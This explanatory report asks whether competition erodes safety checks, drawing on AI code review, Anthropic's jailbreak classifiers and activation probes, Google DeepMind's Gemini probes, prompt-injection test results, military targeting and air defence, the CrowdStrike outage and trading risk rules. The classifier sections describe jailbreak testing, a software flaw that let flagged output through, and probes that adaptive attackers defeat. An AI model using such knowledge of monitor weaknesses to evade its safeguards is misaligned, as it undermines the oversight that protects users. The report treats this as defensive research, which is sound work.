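Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reads before they become part of the shared code. This human review makes it reasonable to let an agent edit files unsupervised, so it matters whether reviewers can keep up.

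The volume of code to review is growing. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, although those who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. If a team's output grows by a quarter and the number of reviewers doesn't, each reviewer has to spend more time or read less carefully.

OpenAI has added an automatic reviewer that examines every pull request inside the company. OpenAI tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss somewhat more problems, because "a system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed."

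There is little evidence about the quality of review. *From human centric to agentic code review* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post, summarizes a study that found "code smells", signs of poor design such as duplicated code, in 69–76% of reviews by people alone and 78–94% of those involving AI. This could mean that AI makes review worse, or that teams use AI on worse or more complicated code. The figures don't show how much time human reviewers spent or how many serious bugs they missed. It is unclear whether human review is keeping pace with AI-written code, and no study has isolated competition as a reason for cutting it short.

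### How safety classifiers became cheap

The best evidence that making a check cheaper to run can keep it in use comes from filters that stop AI models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples based on a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and forbid. They mainly targeted jailbreaks, which are requests written to defeat a model's safeguards.

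Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their filters had to let answers stream with only a short wait for the first token. The output classifier therefore estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high. In automated tests, a model with the classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, up from 14% without them.

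During testing, a delay in cutting off harmful answers made it seem that someone had found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, or several sentences, after each flag.

The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse 0.38% more of ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues considered this practical. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that the extra computing and refusals had limited the system's viability. The pressure on the classifiers came more from the computing bill for millions of conversations than from delay.

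Cunningham and colleagues first made the classifiers stronger by having them read each answer together with the request, which increased the computation needed by half. They then reduced the computation by having a small classifier screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe.

As a language model writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results to score how harmful the conversation looks. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. On one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. An earlier Anthropic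 paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

| System in Cunningham and colleagues' tests | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
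| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The check clearly came to need less computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. It is less certain that this fourth system is harder to break than the third, because testers found only one serious weakness in it, in about 198,000 attempts. But the three newer systems together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first, so the check did not become weaker.

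Google DeepMind reached a similar result with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and has deployed such probes in its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every conversation with an equally capable model could double the cost of the service. They instead had a probe decide the clear cases and a language model decide the rest. This made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, their methods did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their requests until one succeeded. Probes trained on short conversations also did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them.

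These results support the prediction that companies keep checks whose overhead has become low, but they don't show that low overhead is sufficient. Anthropic built its first classifiers to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, so it had a reason to reduce their overhead when it might otherwise have dropped them. A company without such a commitment might have stopped at the 23.7% overhead.

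### Is competition between AI companies to blame?

Competition could lead companies to weaken or strengthen checks. Anthropic promoted auto mode partly as a way to get more work done, which favors fewer interruptions. But in the same announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode's security with OpenAI's. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

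Nearly all the protection in the Claude results came from the models themselves rather than auto mode, because on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded with approval switched off. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. Still, Anthropic advertised such figures, which suggests that some customers choose an agent partly for its safety, as Askell and colleagues argued they would if they could recognize an unsafe product.

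No study has isolated competition as the cause of any change described here. A study could compare similar products whose makers face different amounts of competition, or follow a company's checks before and after a rival releases a faster product. When companies explain the changes, they mention delay, fatigue, cost and unfinished work, but they have little reason to admit that they weakened a check to keep up with a competitor.

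A real latency race is most likely among agents that trade or bid for their users. Anthropic's study of tool calls found a cluster of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Language models are too slow for the arbitrage opportunities on Binance that disappear within 10 milliseconds. But if such agents compete with one another for opportunities that last a few seconds, an agent could lose because it runs a safety check that takes 1.5 seconds.

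## Does rivalry in war and cyber defence shorten human review?

In air defence, the need to act before an enemy does has clearly shortened human review. A crew may have a minute or less to decide, and some systems can fire on their own. The evidence is weaker for AI-assisted targeting, because armed forces publish how many targets they strike but not how long anyone spends checking each one. In cyber defence, companies have tested some updates less thoroughly to block attackers sooner. One such update crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024.

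Enemies have no exchange or regulator that can impose a common rule on them. Delay can also do more damage than it does in trading, where losing a race means that another firm gets the money. If a missile defence system fires too late, people can die. Dropping a check may therefore be the right choice even for the people who would suffer from the system's mistakes.

### The fear of being slower

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if a rival handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster. Even a country that only suspects its enemy has done this has a reason to remove its own human checks if it thinks the slower side will lose. The enemy can reason the same way, so both may remove their checks, as the two trading firms do.

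The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed the argument in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 journal article. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes the article as being about how autonomous weapons affect arms races, crises and wartime escalation. Speed could make a crisis more dangerous because it helps whoever moves first. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warns that a country fighting at machine speed might win or lose sooner. A government that fears a sudden defeat has less time to negotiate and more reason to attack first. Horowitz also expects leaders to be more willing to automate their nuclear forces if they doubt those forces would survive a first strike.

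Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, calls the worst outcome a "flash war". Suppose one country's drones move towards a border, and the other country's defences classify this as an attack and jam them. The drones' software classifies the jamming as an attack and fires. Each system has followed its instructions, and fighting has begun before any commander understood the first move. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people could struggle to control such an exchange, just as they can't intervene within milliseconds in share trading.

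In the flash crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but Scharre's article for CNAS (2018) points out that battlefields have nothing similar. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests building circuit breakers into military AI. However, an exchange can halt everyone's trading at once, while an army can halt only its own weapons and would depend on the enemy to halt theirs.

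The flash war argument is most convincing where the action is fast, as in air defence or a cyberattack. Software may choose a target in milliseconds, but ships and ground troops take hours or days to move, which gives commanders time to intervene. Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep control. If a weapon kills friendly troops or starts an unwanted war, the country that owns it bears much of the loss, in the terms of the earlier model.

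Automation can also give people more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that machine speed and excessive trust in machines could cause unintended escalation. But they expect well-used automation to make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. If software analyses a radar warning in ten seconds instead of five minutes, a president gains almost five minutes. No known war has started or escalated in the way Scharre describes, so the argument that one could rests on analogy and smaller accidents.

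### Why missile defences can't always wait

A ship's radar can't detect anything below the horizon. If the radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile is flying at five metres, the ship can first detect it about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one at two and a half times the speed of sound takes about half a minute. In that time the crew has to identify the missile, choose a weapon and fire early enough to hit it. If several missiles arrive together, a person who approves each shot separately may run out of time before the last one.

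The attack on the American frigate *Stark* showed the danger of waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby, so it could not fire. The gun might have missed even if it had been active.

Missile defence has a stronger case for removing a blocking check than trading does, because waiting for approval can let a missile through and kill people. Firing without approval can also kill people, if the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents if nearly everything approaching is a hostile missile, but the opposite may be true when most radar tracks are friendly aircraft or airliners.

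### What happened with Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, its computer selects targets and fires unless an operator intervenes, while in semi-automatic mode an operator has to approve the launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait in March. The Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.

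According to the report, the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A slightly longer review could have saved the airmen, because the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But if the jet had been an anti-radiation missile, the delay might have killed the crew.

The US Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone readied them. In early April a battery detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The new check failed because the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

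The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and had almost certainly destroyed at least eight. But its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq. With so many flights, even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody eventually. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

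More human control helps only if operators have good information and enough time to use it. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* decided under pressure, within a few minutes, to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

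### How much review does AI-assisted targeting get?

AI-assisted targeting usually leaves the decision to fire with a person. Software searches satellite images, intercepted messages and other data for possible targets, and staff then review what it finds. The best recent evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps them select targets.

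CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, reports that the United States had carried out 5,500 strikes after 11 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total for one month, which would be about 430 a day.

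The largest figure is the number of targets Maven can process, which is far above the number that US forces struck. An opinion piece from Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relays a *Washington Post* report that this capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 after Maven gained large language models.

None of these figures measures how long a person spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review can last longer than that because staff can work in parallel. If each review took half an hour, the whole list would take 500 hours, which about 42 people could cover in one 12-hour shift each. An army that wants to strike more targets can add reviewers, although it may not have enough qualified people.

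According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while in 2026 one person did the equivalent in two weeks. Even working 12 hours every day, that person would have had an average of about ten minutes per target, including any review. Commanders and lawyers may also have examined the targets. Palantir benefits from making the time saved look large.

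The best-known figure for how long human review takes comes from an earlier war. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for a 2024 investigation in *+972 Magazine* and reported that a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Officers told Abraham about pressure to supply more targets, which may explain the short reviews better than fear of a faster enemy.

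Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the war, as saying that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He was referring to sorting data, so his statement isn't evidence that anyone approved a strike in seconds. Cooper also said that people would always make the final decision on what to strike and when, but they could do so after either a careful review or a hasty one.

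On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Many people online suspected AI. Military investigators blamed human error and out-of-date coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Chatham House said that, as of March, nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part. Comparing the strike order with the agency's coordinates would not have revealed the error, but looking at recent images of the site might have. The published findings don't establish whether haste prevented anyone from checking such images.

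The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. That is harder when recommendations arrive faster than analysts can investigate them. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as intended but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, formerly of the US State Department, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

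Defenders of AI targeting also argue that better analysis can spare civilians, for example by detecting a school that a tired analyst overlooks. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where such harm rose after US forces introduced the technology. The rise doesn't prove that AI was responsible, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons.

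An army's incentive to keep a check also depends on whom a mistake would harm. When the Patriot system shot down an American jet, the US military lost one of its own pilots and had a strong reason to change the system. An army bears much less of the loss when it kills foreign civilians, so the earlier model predicts that armies will protect checks against friendly fire better than checks against civilian deaths.

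### What do the rules require?

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no minimum time for human review. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

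The directive largely accepts the case for automatic missile defence. It exempts human-supervised systems from this senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports decisions to strike and AI that controls them. But a person with 20 seconds and no independent information may technically make the decision while adding very little judgment.

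An international rule could in principle bind every competitor at once, as an exchange's rules bind its traders. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Governments instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries involved will continue talks until 2028.

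The convention works by consensus, so a country that expects to gain from faster weapons can block a rule that would slow them. Campaigners criticized the result as a way to prolong discussion while armies deploy the technology. Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce, because a weapon can look the same from outside whether or not its software waits for a person's approval.

### How CrowdStrike's faster updates skipped a check

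Cyber defenders also face an enemy who gains from delay. The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that looks for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike explained the failure of 19 July 2024 in two reports published within three weeks, a preliminary review and a root cause analysis.

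CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It tested new versions of the program extensively and released them in stages, to a few computers before the rest, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released Rapid Response Content, small files describing suspicious behaviour to look for, much faster so that Falcon could detect new methods of attack. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, but CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers who had chosen an older version of Falcon still received them.

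In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. The files for this feature could set conditions on 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the files accepted any value for the twenty-first. On 19 July, one of the new files required a specific value, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing information. The validator had approved the file because it was also designed for 21.

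CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Installing the file on a few test computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because it crashed Windows so readily.

CrowdStrike said it had released the file partly because it trusted the validator and because earlier files of the same kind had worked. It had tested the feature in March and issued four such files by the end of April. Those successes were weak evidence that the July file would work, because none of the four had used the twenty-first field.

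After the failure, CrowdStrike made Falcon check that a piece of information exists before reading it, corrected the validator and broadened its tests. It also introduced staged releases for Rapid Response Content and gave customers more control over when they receive it. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the rest would have waited a little longer for protection.

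### Did hurried patches cause the outages of November 2026?

In November 2026 several large organizations suffered outages within a week, and many people suspected a link with AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that the organizations gave:

| Date in November | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
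| 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its internal hardware systems |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | A technical problem |

None of these explanations mentions a hurried security patch. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage but did not disclose what its network fix was for.

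The internal network for classified messages at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, also failed on 17 November. This is the only outage with an official explanation that names security patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said staff had been patching security flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, and that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The disruption lasted three days (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

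Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that an anonymous source confirmed Clayton's explanation, although it was unclear whether AI had found the particular flaw. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI did help find the wider set of PHP flaws. Clayton's account establishes that patches caused the failure, but not that the agency shortened its tests, since a patch can fail even after careful testing.

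The evidence about the banks is less direct. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner said that badly installed patches were linked to the banking outages as well as the NSA's. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report in which a congressional official said organizations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems could handle. JPMorgan's "software bug" could have come from a patch, but the bank did not say so.

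Clayton told Congress on 18 November that the incidents were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He also told the committee that organizations were patching and upgrading their systems at an increasing rate (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The higher rate makes some additional failures likely even if each patch gets the same scrutiny as before.

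People in the security business say scrutiny has fallen too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, said that AI finds flaws much faster than people can do the testing. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, described a person who approves a patch after seeing only the recommendation, and not which other systems the patch could affect. All three were speaking generally and hadn't investigated the outages, and some of them sell related products.

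The number of patches creates a backlog, which more staff could reduce. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own employees fix flaws found by an Anthropic model. But defenders are also racing attackers. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs, so releasing a fix can help them attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

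Skipping a test can therefore be sensible, as these invented numbers show. Suppose a day of testing cuts the chance that a patch causes a £1 million outage from 1% to 0.1%. The test saves £9,000 on average. If attackers have a 0.05% chance of using the unpatched flaw that day to cause £10 million of damage, waiting costs £5,000 on average, so the company should test first. If AI makes such an attack ten times as likely, waiting costs £50,000, and the company should install the patch immediately. But if the company can automate the same test and finish it in an hour, waiting costs about £2,100, and the company should again test first.

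## What happened when risk checks became compulsory for every trader?

Since 2011, American brokers have had to check every order before it reaches an exchange. Firms kept competing on speed, but sellers of trading technology began competing to make the checks faster too. By the sellers' own figures, the time a check took fell from tens of microseconds to less than one. This supports the prediction that a check can survive competition when everyone has to run it. But compulsory checks can still be weak. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London dismissed hundreds of warnings and sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

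### What brokers must check

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010 and set a compliance date of July 2011. It covers every broker that trades directly on an exchange or similar venue, whether for customers or for itself. As the SEC (2010) explains in the final release, the broker needs automatic controls that block several kinds of order:

| The broker must block an order if | Example |
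|---|---|
| It would exceed a credit or capital limit | A customer with a $1 million limit tries to buy $1.2 million of shares |
| Its price or size looks wrong | Someone enters 2 shares at $2,000 instead of 2,000 shares at $2 |
| It looks like a duplicate | A faulty program keeps sending the same order |
| The sender may not trade that security | A broker that is not qualified to trade options sends an options order |
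| It breaks a rule that applies before the trade | The exchange has halted trading in the share |

These are all blocking checks, so a broker can no longer let a customer's orders reach the exchange unchecked, a practice known as naked access. FINRA's *Market Access*, a guide from the brokerage industry's regulator, confirms that the rule effectively prohibits it. The rule also requires that the broker's surveillance staff receive a report of each trade immediately, and that the chief executive certify every year that the controls comply.

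The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker can change a limit, and it can't rely on risk software that the customer built, because the customer would be checking its own trades. This gives control to the firm that has to pay if the customer can't. A broker may buy software from an independent company or use an exchange's checks, as long as it chooses the settings. It may also leave some legal checks to another broker that knows the customer better, but it must keep control of the credit and error limits.

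The SEC made one concession to market makers, who had complained about filters that count every open order as if it will trade. A broker may give less weight to orders that are unlikely to trade, if it has a reasonable model and keeps testing it. But the SEC rejected Goldman Sachs's suggestion to count only completed trades, because a fast program could build up a large exposure before the count caught up.

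### What commenters objected to

The SEC received 47 comment letters, and nearly all supported its aim. The main objections concerned speed and cost. The American Bar Association warned that the delay from the checks would make some small firms' trading programs useless. Jane Street, a trading firm, argued that small firms needed sponsored access to compete with large ones. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, feared that slower checks on customers' orders would give brokers' own traders an advantage.

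The SEC conceded much of this. It expected the rule to increase latency, reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, and it accepted that some small firms might trade less, but it concluded that preventing unchecked trading justified these effects. The release estimates the rule's cost in dollars but does not estimate how much latency it would add. The SEC estimated that technology would cost an average broker about $51,000 at first and $47,300 a year afterwards, while the broker Wedbush expected to pay more than $2 million a year for suitable systems. Both estimates could be right, since the SEC's average included many brokers that already had most of the controls.

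Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and the SEC also worried that competition could force them to offer it anyway. Wedbush, which had sold naked access, wrote that if certain filters applied to all orders, the difference in speed would disappear and firms would be more willing to use them. The same reasoning applies in the two-firm example, where each firm drops its check unless both have to keep it.

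### How checks moved into hardware

When software checks an order, the computer copies the message into memory, and its processor then runs a series of instructions. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a firm can arrange for one task, can compare an order's price, size and value with several limits at once while the message is on its way to the exchange.

Companies were already selling checks on such chips by the late 2000s, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight, but the rule gave every fast trading firm a reason to want them. In *Hardware Speeds Pre-Trade Risk* (Flanagan, 2012), Matt Dangerfield of Fixnetix, which sold the chips, said the industry had always had to choose between speed and risk, but that such choices were now "a thing of the past". But in *Trading Technology Tunes Into Intricacies of Market Access Rule* (Flanagan, 2012), Subramanian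 Ramakrishnan of the software company Oracle warned that a delayed order could still cost a client money and that firms would have to decide who should pay.

Lee put a broker's filters at about 125 microseconds in total around the end of 2009. NanoSpeed, another chip seller, later said it could run vital checks for trading in London in under half a microsecond. It claimed this was 50 to 100 times faster than software (WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE*), which implies that software took roughly 25 to 50 microseconds. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA* gives a latency of under 60 nanoseconds for Chicago. The company then halved the latency of its complete gateway, which checks an order and delivers it to the exchange, to under 220 nanoseconds (A-Team Insight's *NanoSpeed Cuts Trading Latency with FPGA Based Nano-Gateway*).

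These are a seller's claims, not measurements by an exchange or regulator, and they may cover fewer checks than Lee's total. But even if the London checks took five microseconds, ten times as long as NanoSpeed said, they would still be 25 times faster than the filters Lee described. In races as close as London's, a half-microsecond delay would have deprived a firm of very few wins.

Sixty nanoseconds can still matter in the closest races, like those at Eurex, so firms there have a reason to pay for an even faster check, as the model predicted they would under a mandate.

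Some checks are hard to speed up with a chip. A chip beside one exchange can't account for what a customer has just bought on four others until it receives messages from them. The SEC lets a broker avoid the wait by dividing the customer's credit limit among the exchanges. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each, but the broker can't move unused credit from one exchange to another. This caps the total but may block a harmless $300,000 order on one exchange. A broker could avoid blocking such orders by raising the total limit, which would weaken the check without slowing it.

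The rule also needed enforcement. In 2014 Wedbush admitted breaking it and agreed to pay $2.44 million. The SEC had accused the firm of letting customers choose their own risk settings and trade through platforms that the customers controlled. This is the kind of violation the model predicts, though the case doesn't establish that Wedbush did it for speed.

On balance, the American experience supports the prediction. Trading firms kept competing on speed, but much of the effort went into running the checks faster rather than avoiding them. The rule was only partly responsible for this, because the chips were already on sale and would probably have improved without it. It is also hard to measure how far unchecked trading fell without a later estimate to compare with Aite Group's 38% for 2009.

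### Why an exchange's check doesn't change who wins

Under the SEC's rule, a trading firm's latency still depends partly on how quickly its broker runs the checks. Several banks and brokers asked the SEC to make exchanges, rather than brokers, responsible for some of the checks. Clark and Ranjan explain that an exchange's own checks increase latency "uniformly and equitably".

Suppose one firm's order reaches an exchange 10 microseconds before another's. If the exchange spends 50 microseconds checking each order, the first order still reaches the matching engine 10 microseconds ahead. The same would be true if the check took a second. Neither firm could skip the check or gain by buying faster risk software.

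This works only if the check takes the same time for every order. In London, small differences between gateways sometimes changed which trader won the race. An exchange that checked new orders but let cancellations through immediately could also change the result, because market makers would have slightly longer to withdraw their quotes.

An exchange can easily test an order's price and size, but it knows little about a customer's finances or trades elsewhere. The SEC therefore left brokers responsible for the checks, while allowing them to use the exchanges' tools. A sensible division would have exchanges catch obvious errors and brokers control credit.

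### What changed after the flash crash?

The SEC had proposed its rule before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. In a joint report, SEC and CFTC staff traced the crash partly to a program selling $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. When fast traders began passing contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the program sold faster. The exchange, CME, disputed how much this one seller mattered.

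A check on each order would probably not have stopped the program, because the program sent many orders of ordinary size. An automatic safeguard at CME worked better. It paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover when trading resumed. Many individual shares had no such protection and kept falling. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had been made at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had been trading.

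In June 2010, US exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes whenever the price moved 10% within five minutes. According to the SEC, order-entry errors triggered pauses in Washington Post Company shares that month and in Progress Energy shares in September. The pauses limited the damage, but they began only after somebody had traded at a bad price.

In 2013 exchanges started replacing single-stock circuit breakers with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. The bands apply to everyone, so a firm can't get ahead in a race by trying to avoid them. But pauses can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015, 1,278 pauses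 in 471 shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

Kill switches let a firm, its broker or an exchange cancel the firm's open orders and stop it from sending more. Of the five exchanges Clark and Ranjan interviewed, three offered some kind of kill switch, and two of those let firms or their brokers set limits that would trigger it automatically. All five could cancel a firm's orders if it lost its connection. A kill switch doesn't slow normal trading, but it can't reverse completed trades. It may also cancel orders that the firm needs to offset a position it holds.

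### Europe's five-second limit

The EU has required similar layers of protection from algorithmic traders since January 2018. The main rules are in RTS 6, which Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* identifies as Delegated Regulation 2017/589. Britain kept them when it left the EU. A firm must check each order's price, value and volume before sending it. It must also limit how many messages it sends and how many times a strategy can repeat before a person has to restart it. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately.

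RTS 6 also requires people to monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. Latency races are decided much faster than that, but a five-second alert could still prevent most of the damage from a runaway program. If an alert had led someone at Knight Capital to stop its system after five seconds, the unwanted positions would have reached about $12.5 million instead of more than $6 billion. However, the five-second limit applies only to the alert, not to the response.

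### How Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created a basket worth $444 billion, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

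The field the trader used to check the total showed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale. A price feed was unavailable, so the software had multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of the index's price of about $7,684. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports that 65 were "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were "soft" blocks, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling through the list. The soft warning about the whole basket didn't show the basket's value because of the missing price data. A final window did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

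The bank's systems stopped most of the basket at several different points:

| What happened | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
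| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading program had split the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the orders. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

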